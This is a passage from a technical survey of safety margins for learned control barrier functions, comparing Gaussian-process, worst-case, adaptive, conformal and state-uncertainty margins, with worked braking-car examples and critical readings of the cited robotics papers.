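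The computation time of exact regression grows with the cube of the number of measurements, N. Faster approximations have existed for years, but Jagdt and colleagues found none with a uniform error bound. They approximate the kernel with a fixed set of sine and cosine waves, so the size of the matrix to invert depends on the number of waves instead of N. Their error bound includes extra terms for the part of the function that the waves cannot represent. In a controller that plans several steps ahead, their method explored about as well as exact regression and took less computation on large data sets.

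### Why practitioners set β to 2 or 3

Many engineers use none of these formulas. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) lists papers from robotics and control that set β to 2, 3 or 4. The early bounds were too loose to use, and every bound of the first type needs B.

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, consider it mostly harmless to assume that r belongs to the function space, but they object to assuming a known norm bound B, because nobody can yet derive one from what engineers typically know about a machine. Estimating B from data is also difficult, since the fitted function tends to have a smaller norm than the true one. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates the norm from samples and proves safety for the resulting algorithm.

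With a guessed β, the guarantee no longer holds, and the bands can fail often. The 2024 study generated 100 random functions of norm 10 and, for each, 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements. With β = 2, the band missed the function somewhere in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the failure rate varied widely between them. The test was demanding because the measurements came from the interval between 0 and 1, but the band had to hold from −2 to 2. Where there are no data, a band with β = 2 extends only two prior standard deviations from the prior mean, and a function of norm 10 can go well beyond that.

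The same study ran SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a system while trying only settings it classifies as safe, 10,000 times on one such function. With β = 2, it tried an unsafe setting in 2,862 runs. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* acknowledges that robots have nevertheless worked well with guessed values of β. But a designer can't tune β by trial and error when a single unsafe setting may destroy the machine.

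### Wrong kernels and correlated noise

All these bounds take the kernel as given, but engineers usually fit its length-scale and prior variance to the same data by choosing the values that make the measurements most probable.

Choosing a length-scale that is too short is safer than choosing one that is too long, because functions that suit a longer length-scale also belong to the function space of a shorter one. When Fiedler and colleagues generated functions with a length-scale of 0.5 and fitted them with 0.2, the bands still contained every function. They kept B unchanged, although switching to the shorter length-scale can raise a function's norm, here by a factor of up to 1.6, and a careful choice of B would allow for this. The drawback of a short length-scale is a wider band between measurements.

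Overestimating the length-scale breaks the bound. With a true length-scale of 0.2 and a fitted one of 0.5, the bands' failure rate exceeded δ for 6 of the 50 functions at 99% confidence and for 13 at 99.99%. Fiedler and colleagues also derive a wider band that stays valid if the engineer can bound the difference between the true and fitted kernels. It contained every function, but its average width was about 95, which is too wide for a filter to use when the functions' values lie between −2 and 2.

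Noise can also invalidate the bounds. The proofs for a fixed function with random noise require each measurement's noise to average zero given the earlier noise. Rates of change computed from successive sensor readings violate this requirement. If one distance reading is a millimetre too high, the rate computed from it and the previous reading is too high, and the rate computed from it and the next reading is too low. Most of the methods in the previous section get their training data this way.

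### The barrier condition with a margin

A filter can require the barrier condition to hold with a chosen probability p, given what the data leave uncertain. Suppose the Gaussian process describes the projected residual a(x) + b(x)·u, with posterior mean ā(x) + b̄(x)·u and standard deviation s(x, u). The slack in the barrier condition, h' + α(h), is then Gaussian with the same standard deviation and this mean:

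m(x, u) = ∇h(x) · (f̂(x) + ĝ(x)u) + ā(x) + b̄(x)·u + α(h(x))

A Gaussian quantity with mean m and standard deviation s is zero or positive with probability Φ(m/s), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The requirement Φ(m/s) ≥ p is the same as:

m(x, u) − c·s(x, u) ≥ 0, where c = Φ⁻¹(p)

This is the chance-constrained barrier condition. The multiplier c is 2.33 for a 99% probability and zero for 50%, which gives the filter without a margin. This probability applies to one state at one moment, and the probability of staying safe over a whole run can be much lower. With β in place of c, the condition guarantees that the true barrier condition holds at every state the machine may visit, as long as the uniform bound holds.

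Suppose the car is again at 15 metres and 10 m/s, and the learned mean is exactly right. The filter without a margin requires a braking command of 3.75 m/s². If the standard deviation of the projected residual is 0.2, the 99% condition is −6 − 1.6u − 0.47 ≥ 0, which requires braking of 4.04 m/s².

### Why an uncertain action gain leads to a cone program

If the engineer knows g exactly, s does not depend on the action. The margin is then a constant at each state, and the filter still solves a quadratic program. If g is uncertain, the variance is quadratic in u:

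s²(x, u) = σ_a² + 2σ_ab·u + uᵀΣ_b u

Here σ_a² is the variance of a(x), Σ_b is the covariance matrix of b(x), and σ_ab contains the covariances between a(x) and the entries of b(x). These covariances are generally nonzero even if a and b are independent under the prior, because each measurement gives only the sum a + b·u.

For example, suppose a and b each have a prior variance of 1 at the car's current state, and the engineer has one record there, with braking of 2.5 m/s² and a noise variance of 0.1. The standard deviation of the projected residual is then 0.31 for the same braking, 0.93 for coasting and 1.10 for full braking. Data from the driver who always braked in proportion to speed also leave more uncertainty about braking levels not used at a given speed.

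The square root of this quadratic expression is the length of a vector L(1, u), where L is a matrix computed from the variances. The filter's problem becomes:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖ over the permitted actions u, subject to c‖L(1, u)‖ ≤ m(x, u)

The constraint keeps a length below a linear function of u, which makes it a second-order cone constraint. For p of at least 50%, the actions that satisfy it form a convex set, so standard solvers can reliably find the nearest such action. The set may be empty if braking harder adds uncertainty faster than it adds safety.

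### Gaussian and Cantelli multipliers

Dhiman and colleagues derive the cone program for a Gaussian process over the full dynamics. When the barrier has relative degree one, h' is linear in f and g, so the slack is Gaussian and the multiplier c is 2.33 at 99%. With a higher relative degree, the condition can contain products of uncertain functions. For example, computing h'' requires differentiating ∇h·f along the dynamics, which multiplies derivatives of the unknown f by f itself. A product of Gaussian quantities is generally not Gaussian, so Φ no longer gives the right multiplier.

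They use Cantelli's inequality instead, which holds for every distribution with a finite variance. A random quantity falls k or more standard deviations below its mean with probability at most 1/(1 + k²). Setting this equal to 1 − p gives:

k = √(p/(1 − p))

This is 3 at 90%, 9.95 at 99% and 31.6 at 99.9%, while the Gaussian multipliers are 1.28, 2.33 and 3.09. The table shows what the different multipliers mean for the car at 15 metres and 10 m/s, with a standard deviation of 0.2:

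| Method at 99% | Multiplier | Main assumption | Braking required (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0 | The estimate is exact | 3.75 |
| Gaussian | 2.33 | The slack at this state is Gaussian | 4.04 |
| Uniform over 1,000 grid points | 4.8 | The function is a draw from the prior | 4.35 |
| Cantelli | 9.95 | The mean and variance are right | 4.99 |

Cantelli's margin uses almost all of the 5 m/s² braking limit. With a standard deviation of 0.21, it would require more braking than the brakes can deliver.

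A barrier on the car's distance d avoids this problem. Its second derivative contains the unknown acceleration only once and is therefore Gaussian, so the multiplier of 2.33 applies even though the relative degree is two.

### Margins in simulation

When f and g are learned together, their n(1 + m) unknown functions cannot be learned by separate regressions, because each measurement of x' mixes several of them. A single Gaussian process with unrestricted covariances between the functions takes computing time proportional to N³n³. Dhiman and colleagues restrict the covariances to a product of two smaller matrices, one for the rows and one for the columns of the combined matrix of f and g. The time is then proportional to N³, a reduction by a factor of 27 for three state variables. In tests on a pendulum and a car-like vehicle, the restricted process was much faster than the unrestricted one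 and about as accurate.

They then steered the simulated vehicle between two round obstacles. In one test, the distance between the axles was 12, but the initial model used 1. With p = 50%, which gives no margin, the vehicle hit an obstacle. With p = 99%, it slowed down and turned away.

In another test, the true distance was 1, but the model used 8. With the 99% margin and no further learning, the vehicle got stuck between the obstacles because the uncertainty was so large that no way through satisfied the condition. Updating the Gaussian process every 40 steps reduced the uncertainty, and the vehicle got through. In the pendulum test, the controller started with no model and used Cantelli's multiplier. The pendulum fell from 75° to the edge of the forbidden range and stayed there.

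These are individual runs, so they don't provide a failure rate. The vehicle's speed is also a control input, which means the vehicle can stop instantly. Kim's criticism of tests in which every collision is avoidable therefore applies here too.

In *ProBF*, Kumar, Liu and colleagues (2021) applied the Gaussian process to the projected residual instead. They compared it in simulation with the neural network of Taylor and colleagues, which has no margin. The test systems were a Segway with wrong parameters in its model and a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, with a true mass of 1.8 and a nominal mass of 1.5. They trained each method ten times, from different starting points, and tested every trained controller from ten new starting points.

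| Machine | Training episodes | Unsafe test runs, neural network | Unsafe test runs, Gaussian process with margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segway | 5 | 47% | 24% |
| Quadrotor | 10 | 38.8% | 11.1% |

The rates varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of 12 to 31 percentage points. For the quadrotor, the table leaves out one training run in which both methods diverged, and a run counted as unsafe only if h fell below −0.05.

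The choice of multiplier makes the remaining failures less surprising. On the Segway, the multiplier started at 1.0, which corresponds to a probability of 84% at each state, and Kumar and colleagues lowered it whenever no action satisfied the condition. The comparison also changes both the regression method and the margin, but one plotted Segway example separates the two. From a start near the edge of the training region, the neural network and the Gaussian process without a margin both slightly violated the limit, while the Gaussian process with a margin did not.

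### Building the barrier around the learned model

A margin on h' cannot repair a barrier that assumes stronger brakes than the car has. Jagtap, Pappas and Zamani (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Unknown Nonlinear Systems using Gaussian Processes*, therefore compute the barrier after learning the dynamics, with the model error and the action limits included from the start. They assume that g is known and learn f, then enclose the error of each component of f within ±β times its largest standard deviation anywhere in the region. The barrier h has to meet three conditions:

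- h is zero or positive at every starting state.
- h is negative at every forbidden state.
- Every state has a permitted action that gives h' ≥ 0 for every f within the error limits.

To find a barrier function, the method fixes the form of a polynomial and searches for its coefficients. A solver proposes coefficients that meet the barrier conditions at a finite sample of states, and a second search looks for a state where the conditions fail. If it finds one, that state is added to the sample and the solver tries again. If it finds none, the polynomial is a valid barrier. This procedure can run forever, and it requires a finite list of actions.

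The example is a simulated jet engine with two state variables, related to mass flow and pressure, and nine permitted actions between −2 and 2. A Gaussian process fitted to 35 measurements of f had a maximum standard deviation of 0.036. The error limits were ±0.05, or 1.4 times that value. A Monte Carlo calculation with a million samples gave a probability of at least 98.39% that f lies within these limits everywhere. The search then found a quadratic barrier, and the simulated engine stayed out of the forbidden region from several starting states.

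The 98.39% does not come from their theorem. The theorem takes β from the 2010 bound:

β = √(2B² + 300γ ln³((N + 1)/ε))

Here γ is the information gain and ε is the failure probability for each component. For 35 measurements and the same confidence, β is above 400 even if γ is only 1, which gives error bounds of about ±15 instead of ±0.05. Jagtap and colleagues used the Monte Carlo calculation because B and γ are hard to compute. Such a calculation needs either the true f, which is available only in simulation, or functions sampled from the posterior, which again requires assuming that the prior is right.

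They also wrongly infer that f has a finite norm because it is continuous. Continuity only means that functions in the kernel's space can come arbitrarily close to f. The space of the squared-exponential kernel contains no nonzero polynomials, so it excludes the engine's f, which is a polynomial. A kernel with added polynomial terms would avoid the problem.

The printed coefficients do not quite meet the first two conditions either. At the corner (1, −1) of the starting region, h is −34 when it should be at least zero. At the corner (−1, −2.5) of the forbidden region, h is 315 when it should be negative. Both corners are on the wrong side of the certified set's boundary by less than 0.1, so a small correction might be enough. But the guarantee holds only for a polynomial that passes the check at every state.

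## Safety margins from worst-case, adaptive and conformal error bounds

A designer who distrusts the prior behind a Gaussian process can get a safety margin in other ways. One is to use a known bound on the model error, which measurements can tighten while the machine runs. Another is to use a neural network's recent prediction errors to bound its next error. Some designers add no margin and instead calculate how far the machine could stray outside the safe set.

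### Subtracting the worst case

Suppose the designer knows only that the residual r(x, u), treated as a vector, never exceeds a length D. The projected residual, ∇h·r, is lowest when r points directly against the gradient, and is then −‖∇h‖D. The filter subtracts this amount:

∇h(x) · (f̂(x) + ĝ(x)u) − ‖∇h(x)‖D ≥ −α(h(x))

Pan and colleagues credit Jankovic (2018) with the first study of barriers that use a known error bound in this way. The margin does not depend on u, so the filter still solves a quadratic program. The guarantee is deterministic. If the bound is right and the filter always finds a permitted action, the true barrier condition holds at every state.

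The size of the margin depends on how much the designer knows about the error. For example, suppose the car is on a level road and its brakes deliver 80% of the commanded braking. At 15 metres and 10 m/s, the filter without a margin commands braking of 2.5 m/s², but the car slows at only 2 m/s². As a result, h falls at a rate of 6, while the condition allows at most 5. The error in the acceleration is a fifth of the command, and this error is at most 1 m/s².

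| What the designer knows | Margin | Braking required (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| The residual has a length of at most 1 | 2.24 | 3.62 |
| The residual is at most 1 and affects only the speed | 2 | 3.5 |
| The brakes deliver at least 80% of the command | 1.25 | 3.125 |

The second row corresponds to the model in *Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026), which adds a term p(x)d to the dynamics. Here d is an unknown disturbance from a bounded set, and p(x) determines which parts of the state it can affect. For the car, p = (0, 1), because the distance has no residual.

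The third row is an example of sector-bounded uncertainty, where the actuator's output lies between two fixed multiples of the command. *Robust Control Barrier Functions with Sector-Bounded Uncertainties* (2021) finds the worst output in the sector for each candidate action and requires the barrier condition to hold for that output. In this example the margin is 0.4 times the braking command, so it is zero when the car coasts.

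If the unknown part consists of several constants, in the drift, the action gain or both, finding the worst case is a small optimisation problem inside the filter's own. *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Control Systems with Uncertainty* (Cohen, Belta and Tron, 2022) uses duality to remove this inner problem. When the constants lie in a set with flat faces, the inner problem is a linear program, and its dual replaces the minimum with a maximum. The filter can then search for the action and the dual variables together in a single quadratic program.

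A worst-case filter is conservative even when the error is absent. If the brakes are at full strength, the car slows at 3.125 m/s² when 2.5 would be enough. The tightened condition can also become impossible to meet. At 10 m/s, the third row's filter requires more than 5 m/s² once h is below 2.

### Accepting a bounded breach

If a filter has no margin, an error in the model makes the true h' fall short of the barrier condition. Call the largest shortfall δ, and let α(h) = a·h. Then:

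h' ≥ −a·h − δ

Define η = h + δ/a. Since δ/a is constant, η changes at the same rate as h, and substituting h = η − δ/a gives η' ≥ −a·η. This is the ordinary barrier condition for η, so η(t) ≥ η(0)e^(−at). A machine that starts with h ≥ 0 therefore always keeps:

h ≥ −δ/a

Input-to-state safety allows a system to leave the safe set, but not a slightly larger set around it. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016) studied barriers under perturbed dynamics in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*. Kolathaya and Ames (2018) developed the idea for disturbances added to the control input in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*. They call a set input-to-state safe if some enlargement of it is forward invariant and the enlargement shrinks to zero as the disturbance does.

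Ordinary barriers do not always have this property, as the first example in Kolathaya and Ames shows. The system is x' = −x + x²u, and x must stay at or below 2, so h = 2 − x. With u = 0 the system is safe because x decays. But adding a disturbance of 1 to the action when x = 2 makes x reach infinity in about 0.7 seconds. Kolathaya and Ames add the effect of the action on h, here −x², to the controller. With this term, h' is at least −h minus a quarter of the squared disturbance, so the same disturbance can never push x above 2.25.

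For the car at 10 m/s, the same term adds 2 m/s² of braking, which raises the command at 15 metres from 2.5 to 4.5 m/s². This margin is larger than the one the worst-case filter needed for the worn brakes.

Kolathaya and Ames note that engineers commonly added a buffer around the unsafe region but had no way to calculate how large it should be. The inequality above can be used to calculate its size. If the designer knows δ and uses h − δ/a as the barrier, the worst breach ends exactly at h = 0. The barrier condition for h − δ/a is h' − δ ≥ −a·h, which is the same as the worst-case condition. A buffer in distance is therefore equivalent to a margin on h' when α is linear and δ is constant.

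A larger a reduces the possible breach but lets the machine approach the boundary faster. The bound also depends on actuators strong enough to push the machine back. With brakes at 80% and a = 1, the car at 10 metres and 10 m/s needs 12.5 metres to stop, so h would reach −2.5. This is below the limit of −2 suggested by the car's shortfall of 2 at that point. The shortfall grows beyond 2 because full braking cannot make h rise again once it is negative.

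*A Control Barrier Perspective on Episodic Learning via Projection-to-State Safety* adapts input-to-state safety to learned models. Projection-to-state safety measures only the error's effect on h', instead of the error in the whole state. The δ in the bound is the largest error left in the projected residual after learning, so a better fit means a smaller breach. If the car's learned correction is never off by more than 0.3 m/s, the breach is at most 30 centimetres.

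An engineer can measure this error on recorded states, but the guarantee requires a bound on it at every state the machine may reach. The paper lists reasons to expect larger errors in use: the machine may encounter states that differ from the training data, the model may be too simple, and training may stop short of the best fit.

### Narrowing the bound while the machine runs

Adaptive barriers suit model errors whose form the designer knows. *Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (Lopez, Slotine and How, 2020) represents the unknown part of the dynamics as known functions of the state multiplied by unknown constants θ. For a car with good brakes on a slope of unknown steepness, the dynamics are v' = u + θ. Suppose θ is 0.5 m/s², but the designer knows only that it lies between 0 and 1 m/s².

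The earlier method in *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) adjusts an estimate θ̂ as the machine moves, but it never lets the machine move closer to the boundary. A modified version drops this restriction far from the boundary. Lopez and colleagues show that this version can switch rapidly between intervening and not intervening.

Their own method allows h to fall but keeps part of it in reserve. It tracks the quantity

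H = h − (θ̂ − θ)²/(2γ)

where γ is the adaptation rate. The filter cannot compute H, since θ is unknown, but it can keep H from becoming negative. For the car, the true h' is the value predicted with θ̂ plus (v/5)(θ̂ − θ). If the estimate changes at the rate θ̂' = γv/5, the last term of H falls at exactly the rate needed to cancel this unknown part. What remains of H' contains only known quantities. The filter then enforces the barrier condition with h reduced by the largest possible value of the last term, which is 1/(2γ) here.

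This update rule always shifts the estimate in the direction that makes the filter more cautious, and it uses no measurement of how the car moves. With γ = 1 and θ̂ = 0.5, the filter requires braking of 3.25 m/s² at 15 metres and 10 m/s. At that speed, the estimate reaches its upper limit of 1 within about a quarter of a second. The filter would then require 3.75 m/s² in the same state, compared with 3.5 m/s² for the plain worst-case filter. A higher γ reduces the reserve, but Lopez and colleagues warn of the well-known problems of fast adaptation.

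Set-membership identification uses measurements to discard every value of θ that contradicts the data. Suppose the car slows at a measured 2.0 m/s² under a command of 2.5, and the measurement is accurate to 0.1. Then θ must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The reserve falls from 50 to 2 centimetres, and the filter never requires more than 3.11 m/s² in this state. With several unknown constants, two linear programs per constant find the new limits. These programs can run more slowly than the controller, because the old limits remain valid until they finish.

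Lopez and colleagues simulated an aircraft flying a half loop with a pitch-rate limit of 50 degrees per second. The pitch-damping constant was known only to lie between 0.1 and 0.8, and a second aerodynamic constant between −3 and 1. Set-membership identification narrowed these ranges by 63.0% and 90.5%, and the aircraft reached 97.9% of the pitch-rate limit. Without this identification, the robust adaptive filter was about as cautious as the modified earlier method, although its commands were smooth. In a gentler manoeuvre, the ranges narrowed by only 16.5% and 77.3%, because the pitch rate varied too little to reveal the damping.

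The test is easy in one important respect, since the action directly sets how fast the pitch rate changes and so the aircraft has no equivalent of a stopping distance.

The method also assumes that θ is constant. It never restores a value that the data have ruled out, so the true value may lie outside the set if the slope changes or if the measurement error exceeds its assumed limit. The method also takes the action gain as known, so it does not cover worn brakes. Cohen and colleagues extend set-membership updates to unknown constants in the action gain.

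### From past errors to a conformal margin

Conformal prediction requires neither a limit on the error nor a formula for it. The engineer sets aside n measurements not used to train the model and computes a score for each, usually the absolute difference between prediction and measurement. To cover the next measurement with probability 1 − ε, the engineer sets the margin to the k-th smallest score, where k is (1 − ε)(n + 1) rounded up. With 99 scores and a target of 90%, this is the 90th smallest.

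The justification assumes that the measurements are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The next score is then equally likely to take any rank among all 100 scores, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. With fewer than 99 scores, a 99% margin would be infinite.

Data from a moving machine are rarely exchangeable, since successive states are similar and the wind may change. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, therefore use a weighted quantile. One choice of weights for gradual drift is ρ^(n+1−i) for the i-th of n scores, with ρ slightly below 1, so that recent scores count for more. The unknown next score has weight 1 and counts as infinite. The margin is the smallest value q for which the scores up to q carry at least a share 1 − ε of the total weight. Their theorem states:

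coverage ≥ 1 − ε − Σ w̃ᵢ dᵢ

Here w̃ᵢ is the i-th score's share of the total weight, and dᵢ is the total variation distance between the joint distributions of the scores before and after the i-th measurement and the newest one trade places. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For exchangeable data every dᵢ is zero, so the weights do not weaken the guarantee. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) restates the guarantee with the same subtraction.

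The subtracted term can be large. Suppose the errors are independent, ρ is 0.99, and a gust completely changed their distribution 100 measurements ago (one second at 100 Hz). Scores from before the gust still have 36% of the weight, so the guaranteed coverage is 54% instead of 90%. A smaller ρ reduces the weight of old scores faster, but if ρ is below 0.9, the infinite score has more than 10% of the weight and the 90% margin is infinite.

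In an experiment on Australian electricity data, Barber and colleagues found that the coverage of unweighted intervals fell far below the 90% target for a long stretch, while the coverage of weighted intervals stayed close to it. They stress that the weights must be fixed in advance and that the guarantee is of little use unless the designer has reason to expect a small drift term.

### Neural Barriers

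In *Neural Barriers*, Pan and colleagues add a conformal margin to their earlier method, which had left a quadrotor unsafe while its network was still learning. Three processes run side by side:

- The filter runs 100 times a second, as before, with the latest network and margin.
- The calibration process recomputes the margin 10 times a second.
- The training process delivers a new network about twice a second, fitted to the last 10 seconds of data in simulation and up to 60 seconds in flight.

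The residual model is a weighted sum of up to three small networks. Each round of training adds a new network and drops the oldest, so the model can adapt without losing everything it has learned. After each update, calibration discards its old scores and collects new ones from data the current network has not seen. The margin D bounds the error in every component of the residual, and the filter requires the barrier condition to hold for the worst residual within that bound.

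Computing a score requires the true residual, which nobody can measure directly. The simpler of two solutions estimates it from successive states, and the margin is then only as good as the estimate. The alternative scores the network's predictions of the next state. It converts a prediction error of q into a limit on the residual error:

½(L_h l_h + L_t l_t) + (L_h + 2)q

L_t and L_h are Lipschitz constants of the true and learned residuals, and l_t and l_h are those of the true and predicted trajectories. The proof compares one predicted trajectory with the true one at two times that are one time unit apart. But the scores come from predictions that restart at every measurement, so the theorem does not directly cover them.

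In the simulations, the robot tried to follow a circle of radius 2 metres around the centre of an obstacle with a radius of 3 metres. An unknown force pulled it towards the centre or alternated between pulling and pushing. The coverage target was only 60%, because a higher one made the robot very cautious at the start. The adaptive filter in the comparison is a different type from that of Lopez and colleagues, but it also needs a known form for the residual. Here it had the correct form for the constant pull and carefully tuned settings. The table gives averages over ten runs:

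| Filter | Constant pull: time with h < 0 | Constant pull: distance from obstacle | Alternating force: time with h < 0 | Alternating force: distance from obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, bound estimated online | 0% | 1.61 m | 0% | 1.59 m |
| Adaptive, tuned | 0% | 0.10 m | 42.5% | 0.28 m |
| Neural Barriers, learning online | 0% | 0.16 m | 0% | 0.36 m |
| Neural Barriers, trained beforehand | 0% | 0.05 m | 0% | 0.16 m |
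| Neural Barriers, learning online, margin from state predictions | 0% | 1.10 m | 0% | 2.62 m |

With no unknown force, the average distance was 0.04 metres. The simpler conformal margin stayed close to this distance. The adaptive filter failed when the force changed over time. Under the alternating force, the margin from state predictions, which avoids estimating the residual, kept the robot farther away than the worst-case filter did. Most of this conservatism comes from the Lipschitz constants.

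Pan and colleagues state that the residual lies within the margin with probability at least 1 − ε, citing Barber and colleagues for the method. They omit the drift term, although their residual changes over time by design. The measured coverage suggests that the omission mattered little here. Across twelve combinations of force, obstacle layout and training mode, the simpler margin covered the true residual between 56.9% and 82.4% of the time, and four of the twelve fell below the 60% target. Coverage was also poor during roughly the first ten seconds of a run.

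Coverage of 60% allows the residual to exceed the margin 40% of the time. An error beyond the margin does harm only if it lowers h', and even then the robot may have enough distance left to recover, so the absence of collisions is not evidence for the stated guarantee.

The physical tests used a 38-gram quadrotor flying a figure of eight past two obstacles, with a required distance of 1 metre from the centre of each. Three fans produced wind of 7.6 m/s. Pan and colleagues raised the coverage target to 90% and used the simpler margin, with filtered estimates of the residual. These are averages over five trials:

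| Filter | Time with h < 0 | Lowest h | Distance from boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, no wind | 0% | 0.07 | 13 cm |
| Worst case | 0.06% | 0.02 | 27 cm |
| Adaptive, residual depends on position | 53.1% | −0.11 | 6 cm |
| Neural Barriers, first network after 4 seconds of data | 1.43% | −0.23 | 18 cm |
| Neural Barriers, first network after 20 seconds of data | 0.38% | −0.01 | 16 cm |
| Neural Barriers, trained beforehand on 150 seconds | 0.41% | −0.03 | 14 cm |
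| Neural Barriers, trained beforehand on 300 seconds | 1.38% | −0.05 | 12 cm |

Pan and colleagues write that the version trained beforehand preserved safety throughout, but their results include brief breaches for every version. Since h is the squared distance from an obstacle's centre minus 1, a value of −0.05 means the quadrotor was about 2.5 centimetres too close, and −0.23 means about 12 centimetres. More training beforehand brought the quadrotor closer to the boundary and made breaches more frequent. Neural Barriers improved greatly on the adaptive filter. It also gained 9 to 15 centimetres of room compared with the worst-case filter, but had more frequent breaches.

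### What each margin assumes and costs

We can compare the margins directly using the car on the slope. The push θ is between 0 and 1 m/s², with a true value of 0.5 m/s², and the brakes work at full strength. For the conformal margin, suppose a learned model predicts the push correctly and the 90% quantile of its recent errors is 0.2 m/s².

| Method | What has to be true | Braking required at 15 m and 10 m/s (m/s²) |
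|---|---|---|
| No margin, breach accepted | A breach of up to 2 m is tolerable, and the brakes can bring the car back | 2.5 |
| Exact knowledge of θ | The model has no error | 3.0 |
| Adaptive, after one measurement | θ is constant, and the measurement is accurate to 0.1 | at most 3.11 |
| Conformal, 90% | The next error resembles recent ones | 3.2 |
| Worst case | θ never exceeds 1 | 3.5 |
| Adaptive, before any measurement | θ is constant and between 0 and 1 | 3.25 to 3.75 |

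The adaptive filter needs the least braking once it has data, because the designer has supplied the form of the error. If that form is wrong, the filter's narrow limits are wrong too, as in the simulations with the alternating force. The worst-case filter tolerates any change in θ within the limits, even a sudden one. The conformal filter works with any learned model, but even with exchangeable data it allows one error in ten to exceed the margin. Raising coverage to 99% requires at least ten times as many scores, and the margin then depends on the largest errors among them.

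### When the state is also uncertain

All these margins rely on the assumption that the current state is known, which Wabersich and colleagues make explicitly in their survey. But a real filter works with an estimate x̂ from sensors, so it evaluates h and h' at the wrong state even with perfectly known dynamics.

In *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, Rober, Jia and How (2026) assume a known limit on the error in each state variable, so the true state lies in a box around the estimate. They divide existing remedies into point-based and set-based filters. Point-based filters evaluate the barrier condition at the estimate and subtract a margin, which may be too small when the error is large. Set-based filters look for one action that is safe for every state in the box. If some of those states require passing an obstacle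 on the left and others on the right, the machine may hesitate in front of it.

Their drift-measurement-robust barrier combines the two approaches. It takes the worst value in the box for the part of the condition that does not contain the action, and evaluates the action's effect at the estimate only:

min over s in the box of [∇h(s)·f(s) + α(h(s))] + ∇h(x̂)·g(x̂)u ≥ 0

Suppose the car's estimated distance of 15 metres may be off by 1 metre and its estimated speed of 10 m/s by 0.5 m/s. The worst state within these bounds is 14 metres and 10.5 m/s, where the first term is −7.53 instead of −5. The filter therefore requires braking of 3.76 m/s² instead of 2.5 m/s².

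This condition alone does not guarantee safety, because the brakes' effect on h also depends on the true speed. After choosing an action, the filter can compute the largest possible loss from this mismatch and check whether the action leaves enough slack to cover it. For the car, braking at 3.96 m/s² passes the check. The check is sufficient but not necessary, since braking at 3.76 m/s² is also safe for every state in the box.

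Finding the worst state takes computing time, and the resulting margin can make the filter too cautious. Rober and colleagues therefore train a neural network to predict the margin from the state estimate and its error limits. They first fit the network to the worst-case margins, then adjust it through simulated runs, penalising safety violations, changes to the proposed action and large margins. This neural measurement-robust barrier has no formal guarantee, because the network can predict too small a margin.

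They tested the filters on a simulated quadrotor with twelve state variables, with 1,000 runs for each filter and error level. The estimate had a constant random bias in each run. The results below are for the larger of the two reported error levels:

| Filter | Unsafe runs | Runs that timed out | Average time to goal (s) | Computing time per step (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier | 17.7% | 0% | 4.50 | 0.47 |
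| Point-based, large fixed margin | 3.8% | 0% | 4.54 | 0.59 |
| Point-based, self-adjusting margin | 15.7% | 0% | 4.51 | 0.54 |
| Set-based | 0% | 2.0% | 4.68 | 45.28 |
| Drift-measurement-robust | 0% | 0% | 4.58 | 2.27 |
| Neural measurement-robust | 0% | 0% | 4.56 | 0.57 |

In a hardware test, a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot had to pass two obstacles using only its own estimate of its position. It underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18%, and the researchers added a sideways bias of 15 centimetres. The robot collided in three of ten trials with the ordinary barrier and in none of ten with the neural one. If the two barriers were equally safe, a difference at least this large in favour of the neural one would occur by chance about one time in ten. The researchers had also set the error limits to cover the drift and bias they knew about, and the errors in an unfamiliar place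 might exceed those limits.

Margins for state and model errors add up. If the car's state is uncertain by the amounts above and the slope may also accelerate it forward by up to 1 m/s², the worst-case condition requires braking of 4.81 m/s², which is close to the brakes' maximum.

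## When no action passes the tightened condition

A margin can tighten the barrier condition so far that no permitted action satisfies it. The filter's optimisation problem is then infeasible, and the solver returns no action.

Suppose the car is 10 metres from the wall at 10 m/s on a level road, and its brakes deliver 80% of the command. Here h = 0, so h' must be at least zero. Even if the filter has learned the brakes' strength exactly, the condition −10 − 1.6u ≥ 0 requires a braking command of 6.25 m/s², but the limit is 5 m/s². Adding a margin raises the required command further, to 6.9 m/s² for a margin of 1. Under full braking the car slows at 4 m/s², so it needs 12.5 metres to stop and hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s.

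The correct barrier for these brakes is d − v²/8, and the filter has to be using it before the car gets this close.

Even with the correct barrier, no action can satisfy a positive margin on the boundary. At 12.5 metres and 10 m/s, for example, full braking gives exactly h' = 0. A designer can make a margin feasible by assuming weaker brakes than the car has. With d − v²/6, which assumes a deceleration of 3 m/s², full braking on the boundary gives h' = v/3. This allows a margin of up to 3.3 at 10 m/s, but the car then has to treat 16.7 metres as its stopping distance.

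*A Comprehensive Review on Control Barrier Functions* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) lists three causes of infeasibility: actuator limits, a barrier that does not suit the dynamics, and badly chosen parameters. The car at 10 metres combines the first two. Badly chosen parameters can make the condition infeasible even when the car has plenty of room. At 15 metres with the same brakes, the condition requires a command of 3.1 m/s² with α(h) = h, but 5.5 m/s² with α(h) = h/4. *Learning for Feasible and Safe Control with Control Barrier Functions* (Xiao, Belta and Cassandras) uses machine learning to choose these parameters so that the quadratic program stays feasible.

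### How uncertainty removes the last action

Missing data can also make a filter infeasible. Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, derived exact conditions under which the cone program for a Gaussian process has a solution. The program requires the mean slack in the barrier condition to be at least β standard deviations:

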